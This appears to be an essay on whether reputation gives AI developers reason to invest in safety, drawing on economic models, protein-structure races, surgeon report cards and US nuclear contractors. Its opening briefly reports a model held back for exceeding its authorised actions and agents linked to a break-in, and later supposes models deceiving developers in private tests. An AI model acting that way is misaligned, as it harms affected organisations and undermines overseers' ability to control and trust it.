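In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished model, at least for a while, which costs more than publishing a blog post about safety. Fear for its reputation could explain the decision, since a second accident so soon after the first would have been hard to dismiss as bad luck.

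Motives other than reputation explain equally well why OpenAI held the model back. Customers whose systems the model damaged could have sued, and regulators might have intervened. The people in charge may have believed that releasing it was wrong. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix it even if nobody cared about safety. The disappointing price investors paid in November doesn't separate these motives, since press reports attributed it to worries about infrastructure spending. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December, so it seems to have lost months of sales through its caution, not the whole product line.

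Developers' support for a slower pace is weaker evidence, because most of it has not required them to give anything up. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of these statements depended on several companies in several countries stopping together, on terms that nobody had defined. Mowshowitz likewise interprets Anthropic's stock-market prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. Such statements may be sincere, since a company that believes its competitors would carry on without it could have good reason to insist on a joint pause. But a company that wanted only good publicity could make the same statement, so outsiders learn little from it about a company's safety effort.

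Anthropic did make a real commitment during the September debate. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever others did, and within days OpenAI said it would match this. By December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* was reporting that OpenAI would allow at least some form of embedded evaluator. Competition for a good name is a natural explanation for matching such a demanding promise so quickly, though both companies may also have hoped to influence future legislation. These evaluators matter more for the argument than calls for a pause do, because they could let outsiders learn about the safety work itself.

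### When a good name is a reason to hide things

So far, the problem has been that outsiders see too little. Holmstrom showed in the second half of his career-concerns paper that a person with a reputation may prefer that outsiders see little. He considers a manager who finds investment projects for a firm. Nobody knows whether the manager is talented, but a talented one picks projects that succeed more often, so every project also tests the manager's talent.

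Safety testing gives a developer a similar choice. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is careful. It could submit its model to a demanding inspection that a careful developer passes 90 percent of the time and a careless one 30 percent of the time. Outsiders raise their estimate to 75 percent if it passes and lower it to 12.5 percent if it fails. The developer doesn't know which kind it is either, so it expects to pass 60 percent of the time, and its average reputation afterwards is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 50 percent, the same as before.

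The inspection therefore brings the developer risk but no average gain. A developer that dislikes risk will avoid the inspection, even if others would find it very useful. If the developer must accept an inspection, it will prefer one that careful and careless developers pass almost equally often. In Holmstrom's model, the manager likewise avoids projects that would reveal his talent accurately and prefers those where he could blame a failure on something else. He doesn't have to lie about any particular project, because he can claim that he found none worth proposing.

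Whether a developer wants an inspection depends on what it needs its reputation for. Suppose a government hires only developers that it thinks are at least 70 percent likely to be careful. The developer in the example gets no contract without the inspection and has a 60 percent chance of one with it, so it will ask to be inspected. But if the developer already has the contract and loses it only when the government's estimate falls below 40 percent, the inspection can only hurt it. Holmstrom allows for such cases, noting that managers are more willing to take risks when rewards rise steeply with perceived talent. He adds that a manager who knows he is better than people think will take a risk to prove it, and a developer that knows it has been careful might do the same.

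Holmstrom's second example concerns risks that only the manager can judge. Each project gains or loses the same amount, and an untalented manager's projects succeed half the time. A talented manager's chance of success varies from project to project, and the manager sees what it would be if he were talented. Suppose the firm expects him to invest whenever that chance is above 50 percent, so that the average chance among the projects he takes is 75 percent. If he is equally likely to be talented or untalented, a success raises his reputation to 60 percent and a failure lowers it to 33 percent. Suppose he then finds a project where the chance is 55 percent. It is worth doing, but it would lower his expected reputation to 47 percent, because the firm will judge a failure as though the project had been much more promising. So he declines it, along with every other project below 75 percent. Once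 the firm realises this, it expects still better projects from him, and he becomes choosier again, until he invests in nothing.

The public may want AI developers to decline risky projects, such as releasing a doubtful model. A developer who fears a visible failure will hold the model back, perhaps for longer than necessary, so concern for reputation protects safety. But the same fear reduces safety when the risky step is looking for a danger or reporting one, because holding back leaves the danger in place.

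How far reputation rewards safety work depends largely on whether outsiders would hear of an accident without the developer's help. Suppose $10 million of extra testing lowers the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent, and an accident that becomes public costs the developer $1 billion in reputation. If every accident becomes public, the testing saves $40 million on average, so the developer pays for it. If the developer can hide nine accidents out of ten, the testing saves only $4 million, so the developer skips it. Harsher public criticism wouldn't solve this by itself. Raising the loss to $5 billion would make the testing worthwhile again, but it would also make hiding an accident five times as valuable.

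OpenAI had little opportunity to hide the July break-in, since Hugging Face had announced it before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Another company harmed by an accident has no reason to keep quiet, but if a model deceives its developers during a private test, only the developer's staff will witness it. Their freedom to speak therefore matters, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found it uneven. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, and the reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Companies can have other reasons for such agreements, but the agreements could also help a company conceal risks.

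### Audiences with different tastes

Outsiders want different things from a developer. In *What Is a Good Reputation?*, Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014) studied career concerns before audiences with different tastes, where a reputation that pleases one audience may put off another. A reputation for caution might have this effect, since governments and some recruits could admire a developer for delaying a model while investors conclude that the developer will fall behind.

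Suppose publicly announcing a delay for safety makes a developer worth $2 billion more to governments and $3 billion less to investors. The delay then costs the developer $1 billion overall. If only governments knew about the delay, the developer would gain $2 billion. Developers might therefore gain more from safety work when inspections are confidential than when they are public. Communicating with each group privately also makes it easier to promise caution to one and speed to another.

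Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard it is to write for every audience at once. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that nearly a third of the document describes things that could go wrong. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage AI safety could damage its brand and its business. The company is therefore on record that safety has commercial value, but the warning can't show how much, because lawyers put such warnings into prospectuses to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. If so, Anthropic believed that investors would rather not hear about those costs.

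The pressure on Anthropic could grow now that its shares trade publicly. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if Anthropic had made the right decision. The founders have some protection from this pressure. Mowshowitz expects a special class of share to let them run the company more or less indefinitely. Investors who disliked the founders' caution could make them poorer by selling, but couldn't easily replace them.

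Governments don't always value caution either. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) describes the result in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could harm its reputation whoever won, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

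The dispute was about how the military could use a model, and a government might object to such limits while still wanting thorough safety testing. But Anthropic's refusal was a highly visible example of safety-minded conduct, and the largest potential customer in the country punished the company for it. Under Forethought's proposed halt to outside frontier training, developers would care more about their reputation with governments. Whether that increased the reward for safety would depend on which part of government awarded the next contract and what its officials wanted from the model.

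## What science and medicine show about reputation and hidden quality

Like AI developers, biologists can rush to a visible result or spend longer on careful work that fewer people notice. In one branch of biology, a public database scores the quality of everyone's work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses those scores to test whether competition for credit makes scientists less careful.

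Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a protein into crystals, fire X-rays at the crystals, and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and a better-fitting model both take time, and the scientists decide when the model is good enough. Their salary this year is usually the same whether they publish first or second, but credit for being first helps them win later grants, promotions and prizes. In that respect they are much like AI developers on flat contracts.

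### Why scientists rush

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither can see how far the other has got. Leaving aside the cost of waiting for a reward, each expects to receive

credit = *P* × *Q* × [*π* × (winner's share) + (1 − *π*) × (loser's share)]

Here *P* is the project's potential (the credit that perfect work would earn), *Q* is the quality of the work, and *π* is the chance of publishing first. Another month of work raises *Q* but lowers *π*. Scientists also try harder to start high-potential projects, so those projects are more likely to have competitors, which gives each scientist more reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that work on the most important proteins will be the lowest in quality.

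The loser's share is fairly large. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a companion study of races in the same field, found that losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. They usually still published, and an earlier draft (Hill and Stein, 2023) estimated that they were only 2.6 percent less likely to do so. But scientists expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

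That mistake could be enough to make a scientist rush. Suppose perfect work would earn the winner 100 citations. She can publish now, with quality at 80 percent and an even chance of winning, or work six more months to raise quality to 88 percent, with a 20 percent chance of winning.

| What the scientist believes | Citations if she publishes now | Citations if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is working on the protein | 80 | 88 |
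| The loser gets 21 percent fewer citations | 72 | 73 |
| The loser gets 59 percent fewer citations | 56 | 46 |

She rushes only in the last case. Similarly, a developer that overestimates how much investors value a benchmark record may move people from safety work to capability work.

### What happened to the most promising proteins

Hill and Stein estimated each project's potential by predicting how its eventual paper would rank for citations in its first three years. They based the prediction on what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explained about 18 percent of the variation. They counted a race whenever a second team submitted the same or a very similar structure before the first team's became public. They measured speed as the time from the X-ray experiment to the submission of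 the finished model, which leaves out the slow work of growing crystals.

Their quality index combined three scores:

- how fine a level of detail the X-ray data show;
- how well the model fits a portion of the data that the scientist set aside while building it;
- how much of the protein chain bends at implausible angles.

The database calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

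The main comparison covers 16,215 structures from university and industry laboratories, each the first of its protein. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race, on a base of about 6 percent. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, compared with 22 months for a typical low-potential project. The resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

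To check whether important proteins are just harder to model, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which is a good predictor of difficulty. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists are drawn to famous proteins. The gap was still about half a standard deviation, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

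### Laboratories with less reason to race

Structural genomics groups provide a better check. Governments fund them to map a wide variety of proteins so that others can solve new structures more easily. These groups care less about publishing first, and most of their structures never appear in a journal.

| | University and industry laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures that led to a published paper | 83 percent | 19 percent |
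| Time spent on promising proteins, compared with unpromising ones | About 2.5 months less | About 2 months more |
| Quality of promising proteins, compared with unpromising ones | About 0.7 standard deviations lower | About 0.3 standard deviations lower |

The two kinds of laboratory did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, but a gap opened as the proteins became more promising. If hidden difficulty affects both equally, the difference between them, about 0.4 standard deviations, is the effect of competition. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate, because the genomics groups publish some of their work and may also race a little.

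However, the genomics groups also put more people on each structure and chose simpler proteins. They took about a year less from experiment to submission, largely because they seldom had a paper to write. These differences would bias the estimate only if they mattered more for promising proteins than for unpromising ones, which is possible.

The most direct comparison gives their argument less support, since structures that had been in a race were hardly any worse than those that hadn't. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise in their measure of competition, because a scientist may fear a competitor who doesn't exist or not know about one who does. So they also compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished their structures about two months sooner, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations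 lower. This supports their argument if competition alone explains the lower quality, which is hard to prove.

A survey experiment avoids the problem of difficulty. Hill and Stein asked scientists in several fields about an imaginary project and randomly varied how competitive it sounded. Those who thought it very competitive said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but these answers agree with the database.

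The lost quality was large enough to matter for drug design. About 35 percent of the university and industry structures were too coarse for that use by one published standard, and about 45 percent fitted the data too poorly. Fewer drugs target structures that miss these standards. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment, which cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since the database opened in 1971.

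### From proteins to AI models

This result applies to an AI contractor only if a competitor could succeed first. Forethought's proposed halt to outside frontier training would remove most competitors, but a project could restore competition by hiring two developers and crediting whichever succeeded first.

The contractor also has to be the one that decides when its work is finished. If the project sets the release date, the contractor can't hurry the launch, but it can still take people off safety testing to get a better score by then.

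The genomics groups are an encouraging precedent for a public project, but public money alone doesn't explain how they differed from university scientists, who often rely on government grants too and still raced. The genomics groups also had a different mission and little interest in publishing. A project that announced every capability record with the developer's name on it would be more like the university laboratories, whatever its fee.

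The hardest condition to meet is measurement. Anyone can look up how well a protein model fits its data, but even years later nobody can look up how well a developer searched an AI model for deception, because finding nothing could mean either that the model is safe or that the search was poor. Neglect could therefore be worse in AI than in biology, since the developer would never get a poor score. It could also be impossible to repair, because a later safety test can't undo the harm from a model already in use, whereas another laboratory can redo a poor protein model.

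The protein scores also fit Tirole's point that people can neglect a task even when outsiders can see its results. Specialists could judge the quality of the scientists' work, but the scientists still rushed because being first brought more credit than being careful.

### Grading heart surgeons

New York and Pennsylvania tried to make hidden quality in medicine visible by publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries. New York named hospitals from December 1990 and surgeons from 1992, and Pennsylvania named both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons wouldn't look bad for taking difficult cases.

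The states' analysts could adjust only for what they knew. A surgeon who examines a patient knows more, and can lower a published death rate by turning away people who look sicker than their records suggest. Suppose 1,000 patients need the operation. Of the 800 healthier ones, 2 percent die after surgery. Of the 200 sicker ones, 10 percent die with surgery and 15 percent without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die and the published rate is 3.6 percent. If they refuse the sicker patients, the published rate falls to 2 percent, but 46 of the 1,000 patients die.

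Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in records of elderly Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. They followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.8 million people, and not just those who had the operation. This was central to the design because surgeons can choose whom to operate on, while hospitals have little say in who has a heart attack.

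Bypass surgery patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues measured illness by patients' hospital spending in the year before the operation, which fell by about 4 to 5 percent. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

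The published figures looked good, with deaths within a year of bypass surgery falling by about one percentage point relative to other states. But among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points (the overall rate was 9.4 percent). These patients also had more repeat heart attacks, and in one version of the analysis more of them died. Average hospital spending rose by 3 to 4 percent. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them.

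The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured effects over at most the first four years. Over a longer period, poor surgeons might give up the operation and others might improve. The results were broadly similar when they compared only with neighbouring states, although the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. Only two states published such figures, so some other change there could still explain the results.

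Dranove and colleagues suggest grading the care of everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation. California and Wisconsin did this in the same period. Data from those states showed no consistent sign of patient selection, and heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points compared with states that had no report cards. But the two states' report cards used cruder data, so the way they counted patients may not explain the difference.

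An AI developer could respond like the surgeons if it could choose what outsiders graded. It might submit a well-behaved model for inspection while its staff used a riskier one internally, or avoid a difficult project that the public badly needed. Grading every model the developer trains would be like counting every heart attack patient, but the project would still have no outcome measure comparable to a death rate. Dranove and colleagues could show that the published figures were misleading because they had records of what happened to the patients nobody operated on. An AI project might have no such records, in which case only the improving grade would be visible.

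### Surgeons who learned how they compared

Report cards can also change behaviour without any reward from outsiders. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, separated two reasons why Pennsylvania's heart surgeons might respond to them. A surgeon who cares only about profit should respond to a grade only as far as it changes how many patients come to him. If he also wants to do good work, he should respond when he learns something new about his own performance from the grade, even if no patient reads it. Kolstad found that the response to this new information was four times as large as the response to profit.

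The ratio doesn't show that the response was large in absolute terms. Profit may have been a weak motive because, according to Knowledge at Wharton, few people look up a doctor's quality report. Professional pride may also include a wish to look good to colleagues, which is closer to a concern for reputation. The finding doesn't contradict Dranove and colleagues, since a surgeon can operate more carefully and still turn away risky patients.

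If AI researchers are like surgeons, a project could improve safety work by privately telling them how careful they were compared with their peers. The researchers would have to believe the measure of care and take the result personally. A surgeon has his own patients and death rate, whereas a safety researcher may be one of dozens who tested the same model, and may not decide how much time the testing gets. Profit is also a much stronger motive for an AI company's owners than a few extra patients are for a surgeon, so the four-to-one ratio probably wouldn't hold in AI.

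### Fund managers who play safe

Career concerns can make people cautious rather than push them towards spectacular results. Chevalier and Ellison's *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), which Acemoglu describes, used American data from 1992 to 1994 and found that younger managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor performance. The younger managers also held more conventional portfolios, staying closer to the sectors that other funds favoured and taking less of the risk that comes from betting on particular shares.

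This behaviour is sensible for a manager who fears dismissal. Suppose she loses her job if she trails the market by more than 5 percentage points in a year. A conventional portfolio's return typically differs from the market's by 2 points either way, so her chance of dismissal is under 1 percent. An unusual portfolio would beat the market by 1 point on average, but with typical swings of 8 points. It would be better for her investors but raise her chance of dismissal to about 23 percent. Fund companies may also have given younger managers less freedom to choose, which would explain some of the pattern.

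An AI developer that wanted to avoid blame would run the same safety tests as everyone else, so that after an accident it could say it had followed normal practice. This would protect the public if normal practice were demanding, but it would do little against a danger that nobody tests for, because looking for one takes time and doesn't protect the developer from blame.

The comparison holds only if the developer has more to lose from a visible failure than to gain from a visible success. That might be true of an established company that depends on one government contract, but it probably isn't true of a company whose owners could gain billions from a landmark result. A fund manager's losses also show up within the year, whereas poor safety testing may never come to light. A cautious developer might therefore worry more about a late launch or a disappointing benchmark score than about careless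 safety testing, because outsiders are less likely to notice the careless testing.

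## Flat-fee contractors in the nuclear weapons programme

The US government has already hired prestigious organisations to do dangerous frontier work for little or no profit. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont made plutonium for a fee of one dollar. The University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for a small fee, and the telephone company AT&T ran the Sandia laboratory for no fee. In 2006 a contractor with much more profit at stake took over Los Alamos, which allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of contract at one site.

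### DuPont's dollar

In autumn 1942, General Leslie Groves, who led the American effort to build an atomic bomb, asked DuPont to design, build and run the reactors that would make plutonium. Nobody had yet built a reactor of any size. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the firm's engineers thought regular production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. The Nuclear Museum quotes DuPont executives who feared that an accident could devastate the surrounding area. One of them, Crawford Greenewalt, said the company accepted out of patriotic duty.

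After the First World War, critics called DuPont and other munitions makers "merchants of death". DuPont didn't want to face new accusations of profiteering, so it signed a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with a fee of one dollar. It let the government keep any patents and said it would leave the atomic weapons business after the Second World War. In return, the government paid DuPont's costs and covered any losses or liabilities.

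Reputation therefore helped to set the fee. It also gave DuPont little reason to chase a spectacular result, because outsiders couldn't learn about the plutonium during the war and the company had no plans to sell reactors afterwards. In the two-task formula, this means the reputational return on capability was low. A disaster, however, would have been hard to hide and could have hurt DuPont's chemical business for years.

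DuPont was cautious in some ways. The physicists in Chicago who designed the first reactors wanted to put a pilot reactor in a forest about 20 miles west of the city, and their director, Arthur Compton, considered the site safe. DuPont found that 8,750 people lived within five miles, and one of the physicists calculated that lethal radiation could reach that far if the fuel vaporised. DuPont moved the reactor to Tennessee. The move offended Compton's group and took away about two months of the time available for testing how to separate plutonium from used fuel.

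DuPont's most famous precaution was to build spare capacity into the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Each was a huge block of graphite with tubes through it to hold uranium fuel. Greenewalt insisted on several hundred more tubes than the plans required, for a total of 2,004. The Chicago scientists objected that such caution only caused delay.

The first Hanford reactor started on 26 September 1944. When the operators tried to raise its power to 9 megawatts, far below the 250 it was built for, the chain reaction died out. Xenon-135, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons needed to keep it going. The operators began filling the spare tubes with fuel to make up for the lost neutrons. In February 1945 the reactor reached full power with 2,002 tubes loaded. That summer Hanford supplied barely enough plutonium for the first test explosion and the Nagasaki bomb.

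The spare tubes in DuPont's reactor protected production rather than people, so they are weaker evidence about safety than they first appear. A contractor that cared only about results might have built them too. DuPont's caution made the reactor more capable, much as some safety work makes an AI model more useful.

The move to Tennessee is better evidence, since DuPont gave up time for it. But the company was also worried about liability. Greenewalt didn't want DuPont to operate the pilot reactor, and he noted in his diary that the company could train its staff there while Chicago carried the responsibility. DuPont's caution also left some risks to the public. At Hanford, its engineers planned to hold used cooling water in basins until some of the radioactivity had decayed, and then release it into the Columbia River. Because of wartime secrecy, the people living nearby had no say.

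Something other than reputation could also explain DuPont's disagreements with the physicists. The company had made explosives since 1802 and was used to leaving margins for error. Enrico Fermi and Eugene Wigner, two of the leading physicists, thought its engineers were following the design too strictly and slowing construction. Both men were in a hurry because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

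As it had promised, DuPont left Hanford after the war, having asked Groves for a replacement in September 1945 and departed the following year. In 1950 the government asked it to build new reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, wanted full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that the work was important. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont had only just received its dollar for Hanford when it agreed to do the new work for another dollar. DuPont ran Savannah River at cost plus one dollar a year until April 1989, according to the Hagley Library's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*.

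In 1988 a congressional inquiry released an internal DuPont memo listing about 30 serious reactor incidents at Savannah River since the 1950s, most of them unknown to the public. DuPont said it had reported them to the government at the time. Whoever was at fault, the one-dollar fee and DuPont's concern for its reputation did not lead to openness about the incidents.

### Scientific prestige at Los Alamos

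The University of California had more to gain from visible results than DuPont, because scientific distinction is a large part of what a university offers. It ran Los Alamos from 1943 and a second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, from 1952.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2004) gives the terms of the university's contracts for 2003.

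| | Los Alamos | Lawrence Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1.65 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Guaranteed fee | $3.5 million | $2.8 million |
| Fee that depended on performance | $5.2 million | $4.3 million |

The contracts were nearly flat. At Los Alamos the total fee was about half a percent of the budget, and the part at risk was about 0.3 percent. The government judged the university against nine broad objectives, one of which covered safety, security, the environment and efficient operations. If all nine had carried equal weight, that objective would have been worth about $580,000 a year.

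Prestige seems to have mattered more. The university had encouraged its two laboratories to compete with each other because it thought competition produced the best science. In 2003, after a scandal over purchasing at Los Alamos, a Department of Energy review found that the laboratory's culture "exalted science and devalued business practices". GAO reports that since 1995 Los Alamos had been shifting money to research from support work, which included purchasing, maintenance and nuclear safety. GAO attributed only the weaker purchasing checks to these cuts.

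This looks like effort substitution, in which work that brought recognition drew money away from work that didn't. But much of the laboratory's weapons research was secret, so the recognition must have come largely from colleagues and officials. GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency that oversees the laboratories, had also emphasized research much more than support, so Los Alamos may have neglected safety partly because its client did.

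Between 2001 and 2003, Los Alamos filed 51 reports of nuclear safety incidents, some of which had exposed workers to radiation. A review of 32 corrective measures since 1996 found that the laboratory had let many of them lapse and that violations had recurred.

Livermore had the same contractor as Los Alamos and nearly the same terms, but the two laboratories managed their support work quite differently, so the fee explains little of how they performed. Livermore had repaired its purchasing controls after similar problems in the early 1990s, and in 2003 outside reviewers found no serious weaknesses in its business controls. It did have other failings. It had fallen behind on emergency planning, and workers at both sites had received too much radiation.

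On 16 July 2004, the director of Los Alamos, Pete Nanos, halted all but critical work. A laser had partially blinded a student whose supervisor had not made sure she was wearing eye protection, and two classified computer disks seemed to be missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that, according to laboratory officials, employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what happened. *Research remains stopped at lab* (Su, 2004), a student newspaper article, reports that Nanos criticised a culture in which some people felt they didn't have to follow all the rules.

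Staff reviewed 384 activities before restarting them and found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns. Over 400 of these needed attention before work could resume. Most office work and other low-risk activities restarted within a month, but some explosive tests remained under special supervision until May 2005. GAO described a long-standing attitude among staff that safety precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary.

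The university already had a strong reason to improve before the accident. In April 2003, mainly because of the purchasing scandal, the Energy Secretary had announced that other organisations could compete for the Los Alamos contract for the first time. The 15 months between the announcement and the accident may have been too short to change habits formed over decades. An earlier threat had worked better. In 1997 the department gave itself the right to end the contract if the university didn't improve in three areas, including protecting workers, the public and the environment. The university improved enough to keep the contract, though the incidents of 2001 to 2003 suggest the improvement didn't last.

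The shutdown also shows one way cost reimbursement helps safety. The laboratory put the cost at $121 million, while the government put the upper limit at $370 million. The government agreed to pay nearly all of it. A contractor on a fixed price would have lost a lot of money by stopping for months, and might well have carried on working. The university risked only the $14.3 million that the government proposed not to pay, though this was more than its total available fee for 2003.

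The university's reputation suffered because it had let safety decline, but under the same arrangement the government paid most of the resulting costs.

### A larger fee after 2006

In June 2006 a consortium of the University of California, Bechtel, BWX Technologies and Washington Group International took over Los Alamos under a new contract that put far more profit at stake. The Center for Public Integrity reported in *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) that the government paid each of its weapons contractors tens of millions of dollars a year in profit.

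Much of the money was for visible production. The consortium could earn millions by meeting deadlines for designing weapons and making plutonium parts for them. It could also earn a bonus for meeting basic standards of criticality safety, which means keeping plutonium spread out so it doesn't start a chain reaction and release a deadly burst of radiation. Doug Bowen, who worked on criticality safety at the laboratory, thought nobody deserved a bonus for meeting minimum requirements.

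The safety bonus doesn't seem to have accomplished much. The consortium promised to meet the standards in 2007, then in 2008, 2010 and 2011. In 2007 it told the government it had set up a board to fix the problems. Three years later, inspectors found no official record that the board had ever met.

GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) found a similar gap between promise and performance in safety documents, which describe a facility's hazards and how the staff will control them. The consortium had committed to having acceptable documents for all but one of its nuclear facilities by the end of 2007. By November of that year, only 2 of the 19 had them.

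In August 2011 technicians in the plutonium building placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. The Center for Public Integrity says they hoped to win praise from their bosses. The rods exceeded the limit for that workspace by about 25 percent, and a few more could have started a chain reaction. A supervisor who noticed the rods had a technician move them apart by hand, which added to the danger because the water in a human body reflects neutrons back into the plutonium. The supervisor should have evacuated the room and called the criticality experts.

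Even if the technicians risked safety to impress others with the photograph, their behaviour had no obvious connection with the consortium's fee. The managers' reaction is more relevant. Bowen, by then the laboratory's top criticality expert, didn't hear about the rods until about 90 minutes after the discovery. He believes senior managers delayed calling the experts because they were afraid of headlines. He also says a manager from one of the companies told him that the laboratory didn't need a criticality programme and that the manager could make more money by replacing the team with his own firm's employees. That manager did not respond to the Center's requests for comment.

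Within about 18 months, 12 of the 14 criticality specialists had left. In 2013 the laboratory's director and federal officials stopped plutonium work in the building to retrain the staff. They expected a short pause, but parts of the building remained closed for nearly four years. An internal estimate put the lost productivity at up to $1.36 million a day. Neglecting safety therefore greatly reduced the production that the fee was meant to encourage.

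| | University of California, until 2006 | Consortium, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Up to $8.7 million in 2003 | Much larger |
| What the variable part rewarded | Nine broad objectives | Production deadlines, with a bonus for basic criticality safety |
| Criticality safety | Failed many industry standards in 2005 | Failed to meet federal expectations in 2016 |
| Main stoppage | Up to about seven months for almost all suspended work, from July 2004 | Nearly four years for some plutonium work, from 2013 |
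| Deaths from bursts of radiation | Three, between 1945 and 1958 | None by 2017 |

Los Alamos was already weak on criticality safety before the fee rose, so the increase can't have caused the weakness. Bowen says that in 2005 the laboratory couldn't prove it was safe. Two months after the consortium took over, federal safety advisers said the laboratory had ten criticality engineers and needed more than three times as many. The new contract put far more profit at stake, but in 2017 the laboratory still had ten and needed 27, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

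The deaths happened in an earlier era of nuclear work. The physicist Louis Slotin died in 1946 after his screwdriver slipped while he was using it to hold apart two halves of a shell around a plutonium core, with seven colleagues watching. No modern laboratory would allow this procedure, but the deaths show that the university's small fee didn't make Los Alamos cautious in its early years either.

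GAO's incident counts don't show which contract was safer. Los Alamos had 23 accidents serious enough to investigate between October 2002 and June 2007, but the consortium ran the laboratory for only the last 13 months of that period. Laboratory officials pointed out that security incidents had declined since 2006. GAO replied that the period was too short to show a trend.

Several things besides the fee also changed:

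- Three companies joined the university, bringing their own managers and methods.
- A federal rule revised in 2001 required better safety documents, so the consortium took over while the laboratory was still struggling to meet it.
- The government planned to rely more on contractors' own checks and less on direct inspection.
- The consortium could earn extra years on its contract with a lower performance score than other laboratories needed.
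- The National Defense Authorization Act for 2015 set targets for making new plutonium cores, in a building that dated from the 1970s.

Outside attention may also have grown, which could explain some of the apparent decline. Government agencies, experts and the laboratory's own staff criticised its criticality safety in more than 40 reports between 2005 and 2016.

The larger fee also came with weak penalties. In 2015 the government threatened to fine the contractors more than half a million dollars for failing to correct the problems, then decided not to. It did decline to extend their contract, partly because of the safety lapses, according to Ernest Moniz, then Energy Secretary. This was a serious penalty, but it came about five years after the photograph.

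### Sandia under AT&T

Unlike the University of California, AT&T received no fee. In 1949 President Truman asked the company to take over Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. He described the job as "an exceptional service in the national interest". An AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, ran the laboratory at no profit until 1993.

AT&T may still have expected something in return. In January 1949, a few months before Truman's request, the Justice Department had sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. AT&T's president pointed out that the government was trying to break up the organisation whose help it wanted. The Defense Department later argued against a break-up because of the company's military work, and the case ended in 1956 with AT&T still intact. Sandia was only one part of that work, so nobody can say how much it contributed to the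 outcome. But even without a fee, AT&T had an important reason, not written in any contract, to please at least one part of the government.

Sandia's engineers earned a reputation for safety partly because they had to deliver weapons that would work when the President ordered their use and would never detonate by accident. In the 1970s they developed devices to prevent a detonation in a crash or fire, and warned that many older weapons carried by aircraft lacked adequate protection. They then spent years pressing the armed forces to modify or retire those weapons.

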